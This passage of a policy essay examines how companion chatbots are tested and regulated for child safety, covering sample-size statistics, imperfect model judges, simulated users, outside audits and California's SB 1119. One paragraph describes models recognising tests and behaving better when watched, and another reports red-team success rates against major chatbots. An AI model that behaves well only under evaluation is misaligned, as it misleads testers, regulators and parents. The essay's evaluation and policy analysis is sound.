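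A single failure in the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 1 in 630. The limit also holds only if the conversations are independent. If the company ran 30 scripts 100 times each, and each script either always or never led to a failure, it would have only 30 independent trials. If none of the 30 scripts led to a failure, the company could rule out only failure rates above about 10%. Variety in the scripts therefore matters more than the number of repetitions.

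An imperfect judge weakens the result further. If the judge catches 90% of failures, a run of 3,000 conversations with no flagged failures limits the failure rate to about 1 in 900. If it catches only half, the limit is about 1 in 500. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that a model judge's errors can also make a low rate look too high and a high rate look too low. For example, if 3 of the 3,000 conversations are harmful and the judge wrongly flags 5% of the others, it will flag about 150 harmless conversations. The company would then report a failure rate of about 5%, which is about 50 times the true rate.

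Subtracting the judge's estimated error rate may not correct for this. If the company believed that the judge wrongly flagged 5% of harmless conversations when the real figure was 5.2%, the 0.2-point error would be larger than the rate it wanted to measure. It would do better to have people read all the flagged conversations, which is practical when there are about 150.

Random testing is also a poor way to study rare situations. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania, so a random sample of 3,000 messages would usually contain none. A company can instead write tests for that situation. If the chatbot passes all of 300 independent tests, the company can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1% of such cases. Because these cases make up 0.01% of messages, such failures would affect fewer than one message in a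 million.

It would take about three million random messages to show the same thing. The 300 tests can replace them only if the tests are as varied as real emergencies and the company knows how common emergencies are. If emergencies are ten times as common on a companion app as on ChatGPT, the limit rises from one message in a million to one in 100,000. The tests also cover only the situation the company thought to test.

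### Whether test results predict real use

These calculations are only as accurate as the judgments they are based on, and little published evidence shows that model graders agree with clinicians about companion conversations. In AICompanionBench, the human annotator's first labels matched the models' most common answers with a kappa of 0.59, which is usually called moderate agreement. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. The annotator then revised the labels while looking at the models' answers, so the final labels may be biased towards those answers.

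Other projects have compared models with each other. Cohere Labs found that its chosen judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, agreed substantially with three of four other models. This suggests some consistency, but models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. They could all agree, for example, in wrongly rating constant reassurance as good care.

Monperrus and Stenqvist have proposed a more thorough check. They would test whether their criteria catch what clinicians would flag, try the system on cases with known outcomes, measure how often two clinicians agree, and look for unsafe replies that score well. As of February 2026, they had not yet done this and were still looking for a clinical co-founder. A company could start more modestly by having two clinicians independently grade a few hundred conversations before they see the model's grades. The sample should include conversations that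 the model passed, so that the clinicians can find what it missed.

A chatbot may also behave better when it recognises a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses cases in which the model reasons about how it will be graded, and warns that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The warning comes from tests of whether the model pursues its intended goals, not from tests of companionship. But a model that can recognise those tests might also recognise when testers have written a message in the voice of a lonely teenager, and recommend calling a friend only in those cases.

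Developers have responded by making tests more like real use. OpenAI takes some of its difficult test requests from real traffic, and Anthropic replays real conversations. This is probably better than inventing messages, but it reuses what people said in confidence, so a companion company should ask users' permission first. The company could also compare a chatbot's failure rate in tests with its rate in similar conversations after release. A much higher rate after release would suggest that the tests were too easy or that the model had detected that it was being tested.

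Simulated users may be easier for a chatbot to talk to than real ones. A model playing a teenager tends to stay on the subject and explain feelings clearly, while a real teenager may write "idk", stop replying for an hour and return with a joke. KORA's team, which applied the test to released products in *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most*, acknowledged that it could not be sure its simulated child talked to AI as real children do. The apgard team acknowledges the same problem and thinks its simulated 7- to 9-year-olds need the most work, since young children are less likely to raise mental health directly.

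Some researchers have tried to make simulated users more realistic. Experts validated KORA's scenarios, and KORA's software can match the ages and backgrounds of its simulated children to census figures. Herlin has asked AI companies to share anonymised data on what children actually say. Until they do, a company can check its own simulation in a small trial with volunteers. If its chatbot fails in 2% of conversations with simulated users but 6% of conversations with volunteers on the same subjects, the company should revise the simulation before relying on it again.

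Tests can also lose value when developers use them to improve a product. According to KORA, the company Pebble switched to a different model provider because of its KORA results, then revised its system prompt and ran the benchmark again. This is a proper use of a benchmark, but after several rounds a prompt may suit the test's scenarios better than it suits children. Testing the product on scenarios that nobody used for revisions would show whether the improvement carries over to new conversations.

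Harm that builds over months is the hardest to find. In *Beyond Small Talk*, Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) studied one part of this problem, whether a chatbot's reply depends on what the user confided earlier. They had a model play 42 characters, each with a different combination of subject and emotional vulnerability, such as career worries and a fear of abandonment. They defined four levels of disclosure, from public facts to emotional vulnerability. The simulated user followed a set course, such as starting with small facts and gradually revealing more, or sharing something painful in every message.

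A second model checked that each message reached the intended level. If a message was too shallow or didn't sound like casual conversation, the software requested another, up to 12 times. The researchers could then give chatbots equally personal messages after different histories. Three models graded the replies using INTIMA and two other tests, one for flattery and one for human-like behaviour.

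The chatbots often replied differently to equally personal messages, above all in whether they accepted or challenged the user's view of the situation. The total amount of deep disclosure seemed to matter more than the order of the disclosures or how painful the worst one was. After four messages of small talk, most of the differences were smaller but still detectable. A chatbot that handles a confession well in a fixed-prompt test may therefore handle it differently after an hour of intimate conversation.

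Kwok and colleagues also compared eight models with the human supporters in an existing collection of emotional support conversations. For several behaviours, the models differed from the humans most consistently when users were starting to draw back after opening up. Few tests cover this stage, since most focus on the disclosure itself. With a companion chatbot, it may come when the user is ready to change the subject or go to bed.

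The apgard team plans a benchmark for risks that develop over repeated interactions, and KORA's software can continue old three-turn conversations for more turns to see whether the grades change. A companion company could go further by giving its chatbot six months of invented memories before a test. For example, the memories might show a user mentioning fewer friends each month, and the company could check whether the chatbot ever asks about those friends.

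A test with simulated users could show that a chatbot fails to notice a user's isolation, but not that the chatbot caused it, because a simulated user has no friendships, sleep or schoolwork to disrupt. Finding those effects requires real users and a comparison group, so the company would have to keep measuring after release. Ideally, it would admit new users gradually so that it could compare them with people still on the waiting list.

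## Who should judge that a companion is fit to release

Test results alone cannot determine whether a company should release a companion chatbot. Someone has to judge whether the tests covered the right things and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The company usually makes that judgment now, but it could also hold itself to a voluntary standard, hire an outside auditor, or be required to satisfy a regulator.

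### Four possible judges

The developer knows the product best. Its staff can read the system prompt, rerun a failed conversation within the hour and postpone a release the same day, while an outsider might need weeks to understand how the product works. But the developer also earns money by releasing it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) cites leaked documents that describe Meta training chatbots to message users first, to improve "re-engagement and user retention".

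*Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) points out that competition also corrects excessive caution better than it corrects carelessness. A chatbot that refuses too many requests loses users to one that refuses fewer, so the company soon notices. Users whom a chatbot has harmed rarely stop using it, and often nobody else hears about the harm, so a company that watches its sales will take much longer to learn that it has been careless.

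A voluntary standard gives developers something other than their own rules to measure themselves against. Experts can revise it without waiting for a legislature, and one standard can serve many countries. Ambrose favours industry standards, along with transparency and parental controls, partly because nearly 100 state bills could leave companies with conflicting rules. But a company can drop a voluntary standard when it becomes inconvenient. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, reports that large AI companies have followed only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. JCOTS, the Virginia commission, cites social media as a similar case, because it considers voluntary commitments there largely ineffective.

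An outside auditor has less to gain from a release and can compare several companies. But auditors depend on the company they audit for documents and usually for their fee, and they may check only that it followed its own procedures.

A regulator can demand documents and impose penalties, but it may not understand the documents it receives. JCOTS notes that Virginia has no oversight agency with the technical expertise to implement an AI law, and that attorneys general are often short of staff and money. Approving every change in advance would also be impractical, because a company can rewrite a companion's persona prompt in minutes. A regulator would have to review only major changes and leave the rest to the company, which makes the company's own records important.

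### What an impact assessment adds to a test

Those records can take the form of an impact assessment, a documented study of a system's likely effects on people, which the company writes before release and updates afterwards. It covers what the chatbot writes, as a model test does, but also the rest of the product and the people around it, much as the release framework by Bergman and colleagues does.

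Suppose a companion messages its users at 11 p.m. Every reply in the company's tests might be kind and accurate, but assessors would also ask how many 14-year-olds the message keeps awake, who chose the hour, and what the company will do if users start sleeping less. They would use test results as part of their evidence, but they could not answer these questions from transcripts, however many they read.

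ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in 2025, gives organisations guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect individuals and society. It covers all kinds of AI system, so a companion company must work out for itself that it should consider harms such as grief after an update. The engineering body IEEE has addressed companionship more directly. Its standard IEEE 7014 covers emulated empathy, which is language that imitates empathy without any feeling behind it. According to JCOTS, IEEE added a recommended practice in 2026 on emulated empathy in general-purpose systems that act as partners, in settings from schools to workplaces. All three documents are voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them. JCOTS also found no established standards for chatbots that serve emotional or relational needs, so an assessor has guidance on what to consider but no agreed level of acceptable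 risk.

Assessments based on children's rights cover more than whether a product is dangerous. JCOTS describes age-appropriate design codes, which centre on the child's best interests and balance children's rights against the roles of parents, governments and companies. IEEE's standard on the subject recommends risk assessments, a ban on exploitative features, terms that minors can understand, and ways to complain and seek redress. California, Maryland, Nebraska, Vermont and South Carolina have passed some version of such a code.

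The difference could matter when a company plans to alert parents whenever a child discusses sexuality with the chatbot. Someone working from a list of harms might count the alert as a safeguard. A child-rights assessment would also cover the loss of privacy and what happens to a gay 15-year-old whose parents react badly. Teenagers should be involved in that assessment, since JCOTS observes that companies and lawmakers often design platforms and policies without them.

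### What outsiders found in released products

Two outside evaluations give some idea of how well developers have judged their own products. Both cover general-purpose assistants, which many people use for companionship.

Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) assessed ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI with psychiatrists from Stanford's Brainstorm lab. The testers used teen accounts where the company offered them and played teenagers with conditions such as anxiety, eating disorders and psychosis, first in single messages and then in longer conversations where symptoms emerged gradually. They checked whether the chatbot recognised that the person might be in danger and took reasonable steps to prevent harm.

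Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, rated this use of chatbots an "unacceptable" risk for teenagers. The chatbots often gave good answers to clear, single messages, and their handling of explicit talk of suicide had improved significantly. But in longer conversations they missed warning signs, drifted to side issues, and offered general advice when they should have referred the teenager to a professional.

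The testers' findings partly support OpenAI's account of its October 2025 update, which reported large improvements in sensitive conversations. The testers used ChatGPT under the Model Spec of 27 October, so they probably tested the updated version. They agreed that it had improved where OpenAI had concentrated its effort, but they found failures in conditions and conversation lengths that it had given less attention. OpenAI's figures could be accurate and still be a poor basis for telling parents that the product was safe.

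The assessment did not follow any real teenagers, check whether they would act on the advice, or test parental notifications. Claude had no teen protections to test because Anthropic requires users to be adults. An overall rating also gives little information about how often a failure occurs, which a company would need to know to decide what to correct first.

In October 2026, Common Sense Media also rated ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk because the chatbot did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or professional, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. Common Sense Media gave this rating despite a possible conflict of interest. Earlier that year, it had worked with OpenAI on a ballot measure to regulate chatbots in California, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026).

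The second evaluation is the June 2026 audit by Steel and colleagues at McGill University. They attacked the same four companies' products 420 times in English and French, using multi-turn conversations designed to draw out harmful content. The attacks covered six of the seven kinds of harm named in Canada's Bill C-34. The researchers left out child sexual abuse material for legal reasons. The products generated the harmful content in full in 145 of the attacks (35%).

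They tested most of the products through both the public app and the API, which other companies use to build on a model. Through the API, attacks succeeded in 62% of runs against both ChatGPT and Gemini and in 2% of runs against Anthropic's Haiku model. Through the public apps, the rate was 67% for Gemini, 38% for ChatGPT and 5% for Meta AI, which blocked many requests before the model could answer. Claude's app also refused reliably.

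Haiku's 2% corresponds to one success in 60 runs, so its true rate under these attacks could be as high as about 9%, still far below 62%. Steel and colleagues conclude that the gap is a design choice that companies can correct, which seems right, since competitors with similar technology had already corrected it. The comparison between ChatGPT's app and its API is less clear because the app mostly served a smaller model than the one tested through the API, so the app's extra safeguards may not explain the lower rate.

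The API results are more worrying for a start-up building a companion, because its product may lack the filters that a large company adds to its own app. In one set of attacks about self-harm by children, ChatGPT's API produced a monologue justifying severe food restriction in two of six attempts.

As with other red teaming, these rates do not estimate what ordinary users encounter. The audit did not measure excessive refusal, so a chatbot that blocked every sad message would have done well. It also did not cover attachment, which builds up without anyone requesting forbidden content.

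Dedicated companions have been studied less, but their results are worse. In the study of adolescent emergencies that JCOTS cites, companion chatbots gave specific referrals 11.1% of the time, compared with 73.3% for general assistants. Only 46.7% of the companions had an explicit content policy on self-harm, while all the general assistants had one. An inspector could have found that a policy was missing without testing the chatbot in conversation.

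Developers may have run checks but tested for the wrong things, or they may have found the failures and released the product anyway. The first problem calls for better tests, and the second for somebody with the power to object. Outsiders need access to the company's records to tell which happened, because the product alone doesn't show it.

### When the legal duties begin

Few companies have to open those records yet. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children. Tobey and colleagues compared 12 state companion laws. Those of New York, California and Hawaii were in effect by September 2026, and the other nine take effect in 2027. California's existing law, SB 243, requires companies to publish their procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, they must also report each year to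 the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post data from the reports online.

California went further on 10 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The law is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT gave him tips. Its text (CalMatters, 2026) is the most detailed example here of a legal duty to assess a companion before release.

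From 1 July 2027, a company that lets children use its companion must complete a risk assessment before offering Californians a new or substantially modified version. The assessment summarises the company's evaluations of physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious invasions of privacy and unlawful discrimination. It also describes the methods, the benchmarks consulted and any outside experts who helped develop new tests. A company that used only public benchmarks must justify not running other tests. After the assessment, all companies covered must take reasonable measures against the risks they have identified.

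This last duty covers only the risks that the assessment identifies, so a company that looks less carefully will find fewer risks it has to mitigate. An outside audit could reveal a shallow assessment, but legislators weakened the audit provisions before passing the bill.

| | Draft of June 2026 | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of audits | Every year, starting 180 days after the attorney general adopts rules | By January 2029 or before the company's first release, whichever is later, then every two years |
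| Full audit report | Goes to the attorney general | Attorney general receives a summary and can request the report for cause |
| Access for others | Researchers can study anonymised, combined audit data | Company posts a high-level summary online |
| Official overview | Attorney general reports publicly each year | None required |
| Evidence in the risk assessment | Includes differences between age groups and data from actual use | Summary of evaluations and methods |

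The enacted law also requires an extra audit before a major change if the company's own assessment shows that the change increases the risk to children. The auditor reports on whether the company has adopted and followed policies that comply with the law, and describes how it tested its safeguards. The law does not require a favourable report before release, so the company still decides whether the product is fit to release, though prosecutors can seek up to $15,000 per affected child for an intentional violation.

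The law contains two versions of the audit section, and which one applies depends on whether another bill, AB 1405, takes effect by January 2027. If it does not, the company and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The company may still choose and pay its auditor, so an auditor who hopes to be hired again in two years has some reason to be lenient.

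Until 2032, companies with annual revenue below $500 million need no audit. Character.AI's revenue in 2025 was at most about $64 million, so a company of its size would be exempt even though millions of people used its product. A threshold based on the number of users would fit the risk better. Virginia's SB 796, a bill from the 2026 session, would have covered operators with at least 500,000 monthly users worldwide. The case for exempting small firms is that audits cost them proportionately more, a complaint the American Innovators Network made about the California bill. A state could reduce this burden by subsidising audits or letting small firms that use the same model share part of the work.

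Canada may take a different route. Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, would create an independent Digital Safety Commission and set safety duties specific to consumer chatbots. Steel and colleagues support regulating the finished product rather than the model alone, an approach they also find in the EU's AI Act. Their audit gives a good reason for this, since the filters around a model and the choice of model both affect what reaches the user.

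### The dispute over a duty of care

Policymakers disagree about whether to give companies a list of specific requirements or a general duty of care. Under a duty of care, a company must take reasonable precautions against harm it could foresee, even if no rule mentions the feature that causes it. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to make companies owe this duty to minors and publish the results of their safety evaluations.

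Suppose a company launches a group chat in which five characters always take a child's side against her friends. A list of forbidden statements might not cover this, since each character could be polite and admit to being a machine. Under a duty of care, the company would have to consider whether the feature could foreseeably isolate her. If it didn't, her family could cite that failure against it in court.

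The drawback is that a start-up cannot be sure what a court will consider reasonable three years later, whereas it can easily check whether it has switched off notifications for children. It might respond by removing useful features along with dangerous ones. Ambrose wants lawmakers to prefer targeted safeguards against documented harms, and warns them against moral panic. But this approach works poorly for harms that take years to appear, because companies hold much of the information needed to document them.

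An earlier draft of SB 1119 would have required companies to ensure that a companion posed no unreasonable risk of the listed harms to minors. The enacted law omits this general duty. It lets a child who suffers actual harm sue over certain violations, such as a missing crisis procedure, but only public prosecutors can enforce the requirement to assess risks.

Industry groups had opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) called it "an important step in the right direction", but according to the committee's analysis, the coalition objected to prescriptive and burdensome requirements. Some supporters, including Children Now and Encode, wanted a stronger bill. OpenAI supported the final law. Corporate support is hard to interpret, since a company may want good rules or merely rules it can tolerate. McQue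 (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies have tried to word state rules to exempt some of their key products.

JCOTS stands between the two camps. It accepts that there is little evidence yet linking design features to harm across the population, but argues that the extreme harm some users have suffered justifies legislation now. It recommends specific requirements for users of all ages, such as an easy exit, and would have companies file an assessment of emotional and relational risks with Virginia's behavioural health department. A product could be exempted if that assessment demonstrated its safeguards, rather than because its maker calls it a customer service bot. This would make the kind of loophole McQue describes harder to use.

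The two bills that JCOTS studied also differ on who should be told about failures. The House bill would have made companies publish their safety test findings and an anonymised catalogue of incidents. The Senate bill would have made them tell the attorney general within 15 days about any known death, suicide attempt, severe injury or psychiatric emergency linked to the chatbot. A state could require both, since publication lets researchers and rival developers learn from a failure, while a confidential report can include details that would identify a grieving family.

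A duty to report only known incidents gives a company a reason not to look for them. JCOTS suggests also collecting data from Virginia's community mental health services on crises linked to digital products, which would give the state a source of information that does not depend on the companies. It also wants the reports reviewed after one year so that legislators can find out whether the reports are useful to them.
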